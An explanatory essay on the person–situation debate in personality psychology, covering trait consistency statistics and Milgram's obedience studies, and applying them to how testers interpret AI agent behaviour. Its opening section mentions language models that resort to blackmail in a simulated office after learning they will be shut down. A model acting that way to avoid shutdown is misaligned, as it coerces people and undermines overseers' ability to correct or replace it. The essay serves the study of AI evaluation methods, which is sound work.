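# The Person–Situation Debate and the Attribution of Traits to AI Agents

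## What the person–situation debate is, and why it applies to AI agents

The person–situation debate is a long-running controversy in psychology over whether people's behavior is better explained by their lasting traits or by the situations they are in. Krahé's *Personality and Social Psychology* traces the debate through almost sixty years, starting with Hartshorne and May's large 1928 study of honesty in schoolchildren. It was fiercest after Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment* in 1968, which many of his colleagues took as an attack on the idea of personality. Philosophers later used the same research to question whether people have the kind of moral character that ethics has traditionally assumed.

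Researchers who test artificial intelligence now also have to ask whether behaviour reflects the agent or its situation. For example, when they put a language model in a simulated office and let it discover that someone plans to shut it down, it sometimes resorts to blackmail. If the blackmail comes from a tendency that the model carries from one setting to the next, its developer has reason to expect trouble in settings that nobody has tested. If it comes from details of the simulation, the developer has learned mainly about those details. Much testing assumes that models have lasting tendencies. According to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), a key assumption behind many moral benchmarks is that language models have stable moral values, judgements or character traits.

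### Traits, and what Mischel objected to

Gordon Allport, whose 1937 textbook established personality as a field of study in American psychology, defined a trait as a system within the individual that has "the capacity to render many stimuli functionally equivalent" and that starts and guides equivalent responses to them. The textbook chapter *Allport: Trait Theory* gives the example of a paranoid person who hears a friendly "how are you today?" from a passer-by and wonders what the passer-by is really up to. Because of the trait, the person perceives the greeting as a threat, as they would an insult.

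On this account, a trait is something inside a person that causes behaviour, not just a summary of what the person has done. Allport also thought that no two people have exactly the same trait. Psychologists who score a thousand people on one scale of sociability rely on what he called common traits, and he accepted such measurements only as approximations.

A simpler definition is enough for most of the debate, and it suits machines better because it leaves out the nervous system. A trait, or disposition, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way when suitable circumstances arise. A short-tempered man is still short-tempered on a pleasant walk where nothing provokes him, so an hour without an outburst is weak evidence that he is not. Traits also differ in breadth, from global traits, which appear across many kinds of situation, to local traits, which appear only in a narrow kind.

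Mischel criticised the idea of global traits. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) recalled that researchers since the 1920s had expected behaviour to reflect traits directly. A more conscientious person, for example, should act more conscientiously than others across many different kinds of situation. To test this, psychologists ranked people by their behaviour in one situation, ranked them again in another, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. They agreed poorly, and Mischel concluded in 1968 that global traits were "excessively crude, gross units" for describing people, who discriminate so finely among situations.

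Many readers thought Mischel was denying that personality exists. He recalls a student telling him that a state licensing exam included the question "Which psychologist does not believe in personality?", with Mischel as the correct answer. In fact, he objected that a trait score discards information. If one person is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, and another person does the reverse, they can be equally aggressive on average and get the same score. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) proposed treating such if–then profiles, which are stable patterns in how a person's behavior varies with the situation, as part of personality itself. They compared trait scores to climate averages, which correctly rank San Francisco as cooler than Los Angeles but are of little help in predicting tomorrow's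 weather.

### The situationist argument

Situationism is the view that situations explain and predict behaviour better than broad traits do. Funder, in *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by a defender of traits, reduces the case for it to three steps:

1. A measurement of someone's personality can predict what that person will do only up to a limit, and the limit is low.
2. Therefore situations matter more than traits.
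3. Therefore professional personality testing is a waste of time, and everyday judgements of character are mistaken, because people see one another as more consistent than they are.

Neither inference follows automatically. If traits predict behaviour poorly, the remaining variation may depend on the situation, but it may also depend on chance, measurement error, or how a particular person interprets a particular situation. Anyone who wants to show that situations predict behaviour better has to measure their effect on the same scale. Mischel came to criticise the "zero-sum" picture in which the situation must lose whatever importance the person gains.

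The inference to everyday judgement has a different gap, because the finding that traits predict single acts poorly discredits ordinary talk about character only if that talk consists of predictions about single acts. Funder thinks it is mostly about how people act in general, which is what someone choosing a roommate or an employee wants to know. Situationists call the everyday mistake the "fundamental attribution error", which implies that people overestimate the influence of personality. Yet Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, knew of no study that had compared lay beliefs about that influence with its measured size.

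The argument applies to AI with few changes. An observer who calls a model deceitful after reading one transcript in which it lies has made a trait judgement. A situationist would answer that the transcript is a poor guide to what the model will do elsewhere, and that the observer should look at the prompt.

### Four claims about consistency

Part of the trouble in the debate was that "consistent" can mean several things, and participants did not always say which they meant.

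Temporal stability is the degree to which behaviour in the same kind of situation repeats over time. A child who cheats on a spelling test this week and again next week is stable in this sense. According to Krahé, nobody seriously disputed that personality is stable over time. The debate was about cross-situational consistency, which is the degree to which people who show more of a behaviour than others in one situation also show more of it in a different one. For example, a child who cheats on spelling tests may or may not also steal from a classmate's coat.

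Psychologists usually measure this by rank-order consistency, which means that individuals keep their order relative to one another even if everyone's level of behaviour changes. Expecting each person's level of behaviour to stay the same is a much stronger demand. As Funder remarks, almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office. A believer in traits claims only that the most talkative guest will probably also be the most talkative person in the queue. Accounts differ on which claim the situationists were attacking. Krahé says they were attacking the idea that levels of behaviour stay constant, which even trait theorists reject as a straw man. Mischel says he opposed the assumption that rank order is stable.

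Rank order also has a weakness. Krahé imagines four people, two of whom change dramatically from one situation to the next while the other two change little. The ranking changes, so the statistics suggest inconsistency even though half the group was consistent.

With AI agents, the absolute level of a behavior often matters more than how an agent ranks against others. A hospital that lets an agent handle patient records needs to know how often the agent will falsify one, and it is not enough to know that rival products do so more. Two models might keep the same order in every test while both go from almost never misbehaving in one test to almost always misbehaving in another.

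### Reading a correlation

The standard measure of rank-order consistency is the correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It reflects the size of the differences between people as well as their order. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) illustrates the issue with talkativeness at a party and in a seminar. Here are invented figures for five people in those settings.

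| Person | Minutes speaking at the party | Minutes speaking in the seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 20 | 2 |
| Carla | 30 | 6 |
| Dev | 40 | 4 |
| Eva | 50 | 10 |

Everyone speaks less in the seminar. Eva speaks most in both places, but Ana, the quietest guest at the party, comes second in the seminar. To calculate r, take each person's distance from the average in each column (the averages are 30 and 6), multiply the two distances, and add up the products:

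(−20 × 2) + (−10 × −4) + (0 × 0) + (10 × −2) + (20 × 4) = 60

We then divide the 60 by the largest total that the spread of the two columns allows. The squared distances add up to 1,000 for the party and 40 for the seminar, and the square root of 1,000 × 40 is 200. So r = 60/200 = 0.30. If the seminar figures had been 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 from Ana to Eva, r would have been 1 even though everyone would still have spoken far less than at the party, because a correlation doesn't measure the difference in average talking between the two situations.

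Suppose someone has to guess the seminar figures. Guessing the average, 6 minutes, for all five people gives squared errors that total 40. The best straight-line guess from the party figures adds 0.06 minutes for every minute above the party average, and reduces the total by 9%, to 36.4. This 9% is the square of the correlation, 0.30. Psychologists say that party talk "explains 9% of the variance" in seminar talk, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

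In 1968, Mischel wrote that a correlation of 0.30, roughly his ceiling for predicting behaviour from trait measures, accounts for "less than 10 percent of the relevant variance". The arithmetic is correct (0.30 squared is 0.09), but the percentage makes the relationship look weaker than it is because variance is measured in squared units, such as squared minutes for time spent speaking. Del Giudice (2021), in *Are we comparing apples or squared apples?*, gives a plainer interpretation: someone who scores one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on one measure is predicted to score 0.30 of a standard deviation higher on the other.

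Squaring also distorts comparisons. Funder and Ozer borrow an example of a game in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates 0.45 with the total winnings and the dime's 0.89. Squaring these correlations gives 20% and 80%, which makes the dime look four times as important as the nickel, although it is worth only twice as much. They also describe a way to convert correlations into numbers of correct predictions. If half of a group scores high on a trait and half of the group later shows the behaviour, a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to 65 correct predictions in 100, compared with 50 by chance. That accuracy is useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it is weak grounds for judging any one of them.

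### What an AI agent is

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation that depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that ordinarily stays fixed afterwards. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* defines an agent, at its simplest, as a language model that uses tools in a loop without step-by-step direction. A tool is a function such as reading a file or sending an email. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before its work begins, for instance that it manages correspondence for a shipping company. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop.

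The harness starts the loop by sending the model the system prompt, the task and a record of everything so far. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches some limit. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), an engineering guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. The same weights may behave differently under another system prompt or with other tools, so a tester who reports what "the model" did is attributing the combination's behavior to one of its parts.

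The same combination can also behave differently on two occasions. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early on may lead the agent to open a different file, and everything after that may change. For this reason Anthropic recommends several attempts, or "trials", at each task. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Similarly, misconduct with a 1% chance of appearing in any one run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred runs. Someone who reads only the transcript in which it appears learns that the behaviour is possible but can't tell how typical it is.

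A tester can wipe an agent's record, restore its files and start again with the same weights and opening text. Psychologists cannot repeat an experiment on a person this way, because the person remembers the last time. The tester can also change one sentence of the system prompt and keep everything else the same.

Repetition by itself still does not separate the model from the test. *Personas Are Not People* (2026), which borrows from personality research, offers a compact way to see why. It writes behaviour as

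$Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$

where $\tau$ is a stable level, $s(X)$ is the response to the situation $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A thousand runs of one scenario average out the noise and leave $\tau + s(X)$, a single sum. A blackmail rate of 80%, say, would fit a model with a strong general tendency in a mild situation, and equally a model with hardly any such tendency in an extreme one. To pull the two terms apart, a tester has to change the situation and watch what stays the same. Psychologists who studied children had the same need, which is why they went to schools and summer camps and followed the same children from one situation to the next.

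## How consistently people behave from one situation to another

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave almost 11,000 American schoolchildren, most of them between 8 and 16, chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test the children marked their own papers with an answer key, unaware that the researchers had already copied down their original answers. In another they had to pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a child who did this too well must have peeked. In other tests the researchers left coins within reach, or asked children about their good conduct and counted an implausibly perfect record as lying. Because the same children took several tests, Hartshorne and May could check whether children who cheated in one situation also stole or lied in another.

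Results on one kind of honesty test mostly did not predict results on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. Two tests of nearly the same kind, such as two school papers marked with a key, agreed much better. Hartshorne and May, who published their results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930, concluded that honesty is a collection of specific habits, each tied to its own situation. That conclusion went somewhat further than their data supported. Roger Burton reanalysed the tests in 1963, leaving out the least reliable, and found a modest general tendency towards honesty across the rest.

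Theodore Newcomb found an even lower figure in a 1929 study of extraversion in 51 boys at a summer camp. He collected daily records of behavior, such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table or played alone, and compared the boys across 21 situations. According to Mischel, the average correlation was about 0.14, and the result shocked Newcomb so much that he eventually gave up personality research for social psychology.

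In 1968 Mischel reviewed four decades of such findings. He concluded that the correlation between a questionnaire score and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another, does not usually exceed about 0.30, with intelligence as a possible exception. The social psychologist Richard Nisbett raised this limit to 0.40 in 1980. Trait psychologists objected that a full count of the thousands of studies in the literature would give a higher figure, which *The Person-Situation Debate* concedes is hard to prove either way. Part of the difficulty is that some behaviours are more consistent than others. How loudly people talk and how much they gesture probably vary little between situations, while attempts to impress somebody depend heavily on who is there.

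### What averaging does

Seymour Epstein accepted the low correlations but disputed their meaning. In 1979 he argued that a single act is a poor measure of behaviour, much as a single exam question is a poor measure of how much history a student knows. Someone may be curt one morning because of a headache or a missed train. His remedy was aggregation, or averaging behaviour over many occasions before measuring consistency or making a prediction.

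The effect of averaging follows from a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Suppose that a person's behaviour on each occasion is the sum of a fixed personal level and the luck of that occasion, and that we choose units in which the total variance is 1. If single occasions correlate at r, the personal level supplies a share r of the variance and luck supplies the remaining 1 − r. Averaging over k occasions leaves the personal level as it was and divides the variance from luck by k. Two such averages, each over k different occasions, therefore correlate at

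$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With r = 0.20, averages over 10 occasions correlate at 2/2.8, or 0.71, and averages over 25 occasions at 5/5.8, or 0.86. Even with Newcomb's 0.14, boys' averages over 21 situations would correlate at about 0.77 with their averages over another 21 of the same sort.

In four studies of real behaviour, Epstein found that for many of his measures, correlations below 0.30 between single days rose to 0.80 or more when he averaged over about two weeks. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, studied 42 people on a total of 3,512 occasions, or about 84 each, and found that people's averages were consistent even though their single responses were not. In Hartshorne and May's own data, five tests of helpfulness correlated with one another at only about 0.20, but the five combined correlated at 0.61 with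 the child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

Averaging helps much less with predicting what somebody will do next, which was the question Mischel had raised. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between an average over k occasions and one further occasion is r/√(r + (1 − r)/k). For r = 0.20 and 25 occasions, this is 0.42. With an unlimited number of occasions it reaches only 0.45, the square root of 0.20, because averaging past occasions doesn't remove the chance variation in the next one. So an observer who has watched somebody for years can know that person's average almost perfectly and still predict a single act with a correlation not far above Nisbett's ceiling.

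The formula also holds only if the occasions are interchangeable, an assumption Mischel and Philip Peake challenged in 1982. They had observed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota repeatedly over a semester, using 19 measures of conscientiousness based on what other undergraduates had told them counted as conscientious there. The measures included class attendance, punctuality with assignments and the neatness of the student's room. Mischel and Peake then averaged each measure over repeated occasions, as Epstein recommended. This raised temporal stability from about 0.29 to about 0.65, but it raised the correlation between different measures, which indicates cross-situational consistency, only from about 0.08 to about 0.13.

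A hypothetical breakdown of the variance in conscientious behaviour shows how this can happen. Differences in how conscientious people generally are account for 10%. Personal habits specific to one situation, such as always being late for breakfast but never for class, account for another 30%, and luck accounts for the remaining 60%.

| Correlation between | Single occasions | Averages of 10 occasions |
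|---|---|---|
| The same situation at two times | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Two different situations | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Observing someone repeatedly in one situation averages out chance, but not the habits specific to that situation. In this example, the correlation between behavior at breakfast and behavior in class cannot rise above 0.25, however many mornings the observer adds. Similarly, the average of a thousand runs of one AI scenario still reflects tendencies specific to that scenario.

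Epstein's answer was to average over situations as well. This works even for the Carleton data, where 19 measures had an average correlation of 0.13. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a composite of 19 such measures has an expected correlation of 0.74 with another such composite. Mischel did not dispute the arithmetic, but the composite was open to his old objection that trait scores discard information. Epstein also warned that inappropriate aggregation loses information and can lower reliability and validity. He thought that behaviour is often so specific to its situation that experimental results will not replicate or generalise unless researchers average over situations or occasions, or study events that involve people deeply. This warning applies to social psychologists' experiments as much as to trait questionnaires.

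### Situations measured by the same standard

Situationists inferred from the weak effects of traits that situations had powerful effects, but nobody had compared the sizes of the two. Social psychologists usually reported whether the difference between two experimental conditions was statistically significant, while personality psychologists reported correlations. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted some of the most famous experimental results in social psychology into correlations.

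*The Person-Situation Debate* lists five situational effects as correlations. How much people were paid to argue against their own opinion correlated −0.36 with how far their opinion then changed. Helping a person in distress correlated −0.39 with being in a hurry and −0.38 with the number of bystanders. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, obedience correlated 0.42 with the victim's isolation and 0.36 with the authority figure's closeness. These effects had persuaded many readers that character counts for little, but they were about as large as the "personality coefficient" that supposedly showed the weakness of traits.

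These effects were also unusually large for social psychology. A later review of the field put the average situational effect at 0.21, with about two thirds of effects between 0.06 and 0.36.

Funder takes this result mainly as a defence of traits, since a predictor that does as well as the situations in social psychology's classic experiments can hardly be negligible. But the result also suggests that situations have a strong influence. An experimenter gets a correlation of 0.40 when 70% of people help in one condition and 30% in the other, with equal numbers in each, and few people would call that a weak effect. The conversion removes the apparent advantage of situations over traits, but it doesn't make either influence small.

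A situationist can still object that the comparison understates the influence of situations. An experiment normally changes one feature, such as the number of bystanders, and holds the rest constant, whereas two ordinary situations differ in dozens of features. The size of the correlation also depends on which conditions the experimenter picks. Comparing no hurry with extreme hurry will usually give a larger figure than comparing no hurry with slight hurry. The influence of traits can be understated too, because one questionnaire scale measures only part of a person, and sampling similar people lowers the correlation for any trait. Funder and Ozer's figures therefore refute the claim that experiments had shown situations to be stronger than traits, but they can't establish a general ratio between the two influences.

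Any such ratio would vary by situation. In the 1970s Mischel distinguished strong situations from weak ones. In a strong situation, nearly everyone understands what is happening in the same way, knows what response is expected, and has enough incentive and skill to give it. A red traffic light is the usual example. A weak situation, such as a free afternoon, is ambiguous or allows several responses, so people's own habits and preferences have more influence on what they do.

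In a hypothetical group with equal numbers of cautious and impatient drivers, 70% of the cautious drivers and 30% of the impatient ones stop at an amber light, so caution correlates 0.40 with stopping. At a red light with a police car beside it, all the cautious drivers and 96% of the impatient ones stop, and the correlation falls to 0.14. The drivers' dispositions haven't changed, but someone who watched only the red light would conclude that caution hardly affects driving.

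The idea is plausible, but it can become circular if the only sign of a strong situation is that everybody behaved alike. To test it, researchers have to rate situations independently of the behaviour. William Cooper and Michael Withey reviewed the literature in 2009 and found surprisingly little direct evidence for such a widely accepted hypothesis. Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio provided some that same year. They classified occupations by how tightly the work constrains people, and found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations with looser constraints.

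### Stable patterns of variation

Aggregation discards the differences between situations, so Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright studied whether those differences repeat. They did this at another summer camp, a residential treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Over six weeks, observers watched the children, who were 7 to 13 years old, for an average of 167 hours each and recorded how each child behaved whenever certain things happened.

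The camp researchers chose their situations better than earlier researchers had. Hartshorne and May, like Newcomb, had defined situations by place and activity, such as an arithmetic test or a dining hall. Many different things can happen in a dining hall, and even a stable habit specific to one hall tells an observer little about behavior elsewhere. The camp researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they attached without prompting, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Children and staff repeatedly distinguished pleasant encounters from unpleasant ones, and encounters with adults from encounters with other children. The researchers used these distinctions to choose five situations: a peer teasing or threatening the child, a peer making a friendly approach, an adult praising the child, an adult giving a warning, and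 an adult imposing a time out.

They then removed each situation's effect on the average child, which a trait theorist or a situationist could already explain. They converted each child's rate of a behavior, such as verbal aggression, into its distance from the group's average in that situation, measured in standard deviations. A child who scored 0 for being teased was as aggressive as the average teased child at the camp, even though teasing makes nearly everyone more aggressive. Together, a child's scores form a profile showing the situations in which that child is unusually aggressive or unusually mild. The researchers drew two profiles for each child from separate sets of encounters and correlated their shapes. If the ups and downs were only noise, these correlations should average zero.

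Mischel and Shoda report average stabilities of 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, and somewhat less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach. That profile had a stability of 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when a peer was friendly, and unremarkable when an adult gave a warning.

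Much of the pattern remained when the test included only the three unpleasant situations. This was a harder test because a general dislike of unpleasantness could not produce the pattern. Stability was 0.48 for verbal aggression, 0.45 for compliance, 0.32 for physical aggression and 0.20 for friendly talk, and it fell to 0.08 for whining. The figures for friendly talk and whining were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

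These results are good evidence that if–then profiles exist, but weaker evidence that they are the main thing to know about a person. Even after six weeks of nearly continuous observation, the best averages were 0.47 and 0.48, hardly higher than the coefficients that critics of traits had called small. The children were also in treatment for the kind of behaviour that produced the clearest profiles, so their patterns may have been sharper than those of children in general.

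Questionnaires give some idea of how common such patterns are among adults. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes research in which Dutch and Italian students reported how they would rate in a wide range of situations on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). Differences between people in their overall level, differences between situations, and individual patterns of response to situations each accounted for about 12% of the variance. In a second study, which added reports from people who knew the students, the general levels and the individual patterns each accounted for about 20%, and situations again for about 12%. So the individual patterns, which an argument about persons against situations leaves out, matter about as much as the general levels, at least in how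 people describe themselves and one another.

Mischel and Shoda explain the profiles by how people process a situation before they act. A person first interprets the event, and the interpretation activates expectations, feelings and goals. These affect one another and lead to behaviour that the person is able to carry out. People differ in which of these come readily to mind and in how they are connected. Child 28, for instance, might take a friendly approach as the start of a trick, and would then respond to friendliness with aggression as reliably as somebody else responds to insults. The same mental organisation would make the child aggressive in one situation and calm in another, which would look inconsistent to an observer who didn't know how the child interpreted the situations.

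A researcher may choose the wrong situations to compare. If the features that the researcher varies mean nothing to the people under study, their behaviour across those situations will look random even if it is orderly. The same problem arises when a tester changes the company name or the job title in an agent's instructions without knowing which of these changes affect the model's behaviour.

The Carleton data may also help explain why people believe in consistent characters. Students who described themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than those who described themselves as variable. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the data, they found that the first group's profiles had a stability of nearly 0.5, while the second group's had almost none. Perhaps people who say "I'm a conscientious person" have noticed that they do the same thing whenever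 the same circumstances return. If so, the everyday belief in character is less of an illusion than situationists supposed, although it is a belief in something narrower than a global trait.

### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson kept the broad traits and asked what they describe. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), he reported three studies in which people recorded their own behaviour repeatedly over two to three weeks of ordinary life. Several times a day, they might use a handheld computer to rate how extraverted or conscientious they were being, from 1 to 7. A person's level of a trait at a given moment is called a state. Over the weeks, each person's states on each trait form a distribution with a centre and a spread.

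The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, and their behaviour varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour varied from person to person. Behaviour fluctuated about as much as happiness and distress do, which most of us regard as passing conditions. On this evidence, knowing that someone is an extravert is little help in predicting how they are acting at a given moment.

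However, Fleeson found that people's average behaviour in one week correlated strongly with their average in another, typically at around 0.9. The amount of variation was also stable, with some people reliably more changeable than others. Part of the variation in extraversion could be explained by differences in how strongly people responded to cues such as the time of day and the number of others present.

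*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* provides an independent check in an older age group. Participants' average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences correlated between 0.93 and 0.96 from week to week. The correlations for how much those experiences varied were lower, between 0.67 and 0.82. These older adults were steadier than Fleeson's participants, since differences between people accounted for more than half of the variance in their experiences. Differences between people accounted for between 31% and 55% of the variance in behaviours.

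The Spearman–Brown formula shows why the low and high correlations in this debate are compatible. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a recent study, cites estimates that between 18% and 33% of the variance in Big Five states lies between people and the rest within them. The between-person share is also the expected correlation between two moments picked at random from each person's life, so it is similar in kind to Mischel's 0.30 and about the same size. With 35 reports per person, or five a day for a week, the formula implies that weekly averages should correlate at between 0.88 and 0.95, a range that includes Fleeson's 0.9. Psychologists can therefore report correlations from the same records that seem to support opposite conclusions, depending on whether they compare moments or weeks.

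If talkativeness in two situations correlates at 0.30 and scores follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the more talkative of two randomly chosen people in the first situation will also be the more talkative in the second about 60% of the time. At a correlation of 0.90, the figure is about 86%. At 0.30, the most talkative person in a group in one situation is more likely than anyone else to be the most talkative in the other, but except in very small groups, someone else usually will be. This may be why Funder expects talkativeness at a party to carry over to a queue, while Fleeson writes that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar.

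Fleeson's 0.9 is less conclusive than its size suggests. The participants rated themselves, so a stable self-image could have made their averages look steadier than their behaviour was. The two weeks were also alike. Someone who works in the same office and spends weekends with the same family meets roughly the same mixture of situations each week. The figure is therefore evidence that people's averages are stable over time within a familiar life, but it does not show that they would stay the same in a very different life, with an unfamiliar job and other people. AI agents routinely face a comparable change, because developers test them on one set of tasks and customers then use them for others.

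Allport meant traits to explain behaviour, but a distribution may only summarise it. In *Whole trait theory* (2015), Fleeson and Jayawickreme respond that a trait has a descriptive part, the distribution of states, and an explanatory part, the mechanisms that produce those states. For the mechanisms, they draw on the interpretations, goals and expectations that Mischel's side of the debate had studied. This brings the two settlements close together, though they still differ in emphasis. Fleeson wants to explain a person's place on a broad trait, while Mischel sees that place as what remains after the interesting variation has been averaged away.

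Most personality psychologists now accept the facts on which both accounts rest. As early as 2004, Fleeson wrote that the person side had conceded that traits predict momentary behaviour poorly, and the situation side had conceded that they predict averages very well. *How Stable, Really?*, a 2022 paper on fluctuations in personality and mood, similarly describes traits as moderately consistent over long periods and more so as people grow older, alongside a great deal of short-term variation. Few would now conclude that personality does not exist because behaviour in two situations is weakly correlated, or that a person will act in character on a given occasion because their average is stable.

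## Milgram's obedience experiment, with people and with language models

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments have probably persuaded more people that situations outweigh character than correlational research has. For the first, published in 1963, Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man, as the "teacher", read out word pairs to a "learner" in another room and was told to give the learner an electric shock for every wrong answer. The shocks were controlled by a panel of 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts, and the teacher had to move up one switch each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram wanted to know when the teacher would refuse to continue.

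At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. He pounded again after 315 volts and then fell silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If a teacher balked, the experimenter had four scripted prods, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Robbins quotes all four in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*.

Milgram described the study to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2% of teachers would go to 450 volts. Of the 40 teachers, 26 (65%) did. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men refused to go beyond 300, four stopped after 315, and the last five stopped between 330 and 375.

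### What moved obedience up and down

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, most of them with 40 people. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of these, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts. The rate depended heavily on the version, as the following selection shows.

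| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to go on | 29 of 40 |
| The learner only pounds on the wall (the 1963 study) | 26 of 40 |
| The learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
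| The experimenter leaves after explaining the task | 9 of 40 |
| The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Haslam and colleagues coded the versions on 14 features and found that eight independently predicted whether participants went to the end. The strongest predictor was whether anyone directed the participant to raise the voltage. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, almost none went to 450 volts, so the high rates in other versions can't have come from a general wish to hurt strangers. Features of the experimenter, such as distance from the participant and consistency, mattered about as much as features of the learner.

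Comparisons between two versions of the experiment are less reliable than textbooks suggest. When Milgram repeated one script with different actors as learner and experimenter, obedience fell from 26 of 40 participants to 20 of 40, a drop of 15 percentage points that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Textbooks often cite another 15-point gap, between Yale and a dingy office in Bridgeport, as evidence that a prestigious setting makes people obey. Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together and found no reliable effect of the setting.

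By these counts, the version of the experiment people faced accounts for about 23% of the variance in whether they went to the end, a correlation of about 0.48. This is higher than the correlations of around 0.4 for single features of the experiment, because the versions differ in many features at once. The other 77% is variation among people who faced the same version.

The 65% and the 43.6% both depend on which procedures Milgram chose, so neither estimates how obedient people are in general. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists came to portray human nature so darkly, cites archival work by Nestar Russell which suggests that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance. The pooled rate is an average over the versions he tried, and it would have been much lower if he had run five more in which participants chose the voltage.

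### What a single session leaves open

Milgram tested each person once, in one version of the experiment. His result, in which 26 of 40 men continued to the final shock, would fit a group in which 26 men would always have done so and 14 never would. It would fit equally well a group of 40 identical men, each with a 65% chance of doing so on any given day. Only repeated sessions with the same men could have shown whether they differed sharply in character or not at all, and a man who has learned that the shocks were fake can't take part again as if for the first time.

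Comparing versions of the experiment does show something about absolute levels of behaviour. When somebody else pressed the switch, 92.5% of participants went to the end, but only 2.5% went there of their own accord. If the two groups were alike, at least 90% of people would have gone to the end in the first version and not in the second. That is a serious finding for anyone who thought that decent people refuse to take part in torture whatever the circumstances.

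We can learn almost nothing from Milgram's experiment about rank order, which is what believers in traits care about. In the version where the learner cried out, 62.5% of participants obeyed to the end, and in the version where the participant held the learner's hand down, 30% did. If everyone who would have obeyed in the second version would also have obeyed in the first, the correlation between the two would be about 0.51, well above Mischel's ceiling of 0.30. If no one would have obeyed in both, it would be about −0.85. Milgram's figures are compatible with any correlation in this range, so they are not direct evidence that people are inconsistent.

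### Who went to the end

Milgram wrote in 1974 that he was certain obedience had a complex basis in personality, but he added, "I know we have not found it". In 1966 he and Alan Elms had tested some participants from the first four experiments and found that the fully obedient ones scored higher on a scale of authoritarian attitudes. Later researchers reported links between obedience and hostility, trustfulness and other traits, although some of their studies were weak and many other studies found none.

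In one study, participants in a French television studio thought they were filming the pilot of a game show, and a well-known weather presenter urged them to give a contestant shocks of up to 460 volts. In the standard version, 81% went to the end. In a version with only seven participants, the presenter walked off the set, and 28% went to the end. Eight months later, a caller persuaded 66 participants from the other versions to complete a personality questionnaire, without mentioning any connection with the show. Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, found that more agreeable and more conscientious people had given stronger shocks.

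So the traits that make someone a considerate neighbour may also make it harder to defy a presenter in front of an audience. This gives the trait view some support, because a questionnaire about everyday personality predicted behaviour in a very unusual setting. But the sample was only 66 people, and at that size even an observed correlation of 0.30 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.51. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers also conceded that the show might have affected the personality scores, since learning how far they would go may have changed how people described themselves.

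Milgram's basic result has held up in other replications, within the limits set by ethical rules. Jerry Burger stopped his 2009 study at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out, and found that 70% of participants were prepared to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's corresponding version. That difference could be due to chance. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, used ten switches and also ended at 150 volts. In their version closest to Milgram's, 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten. Neither study shows how many would have gone on to 450 volts.

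### What the participants believed and did

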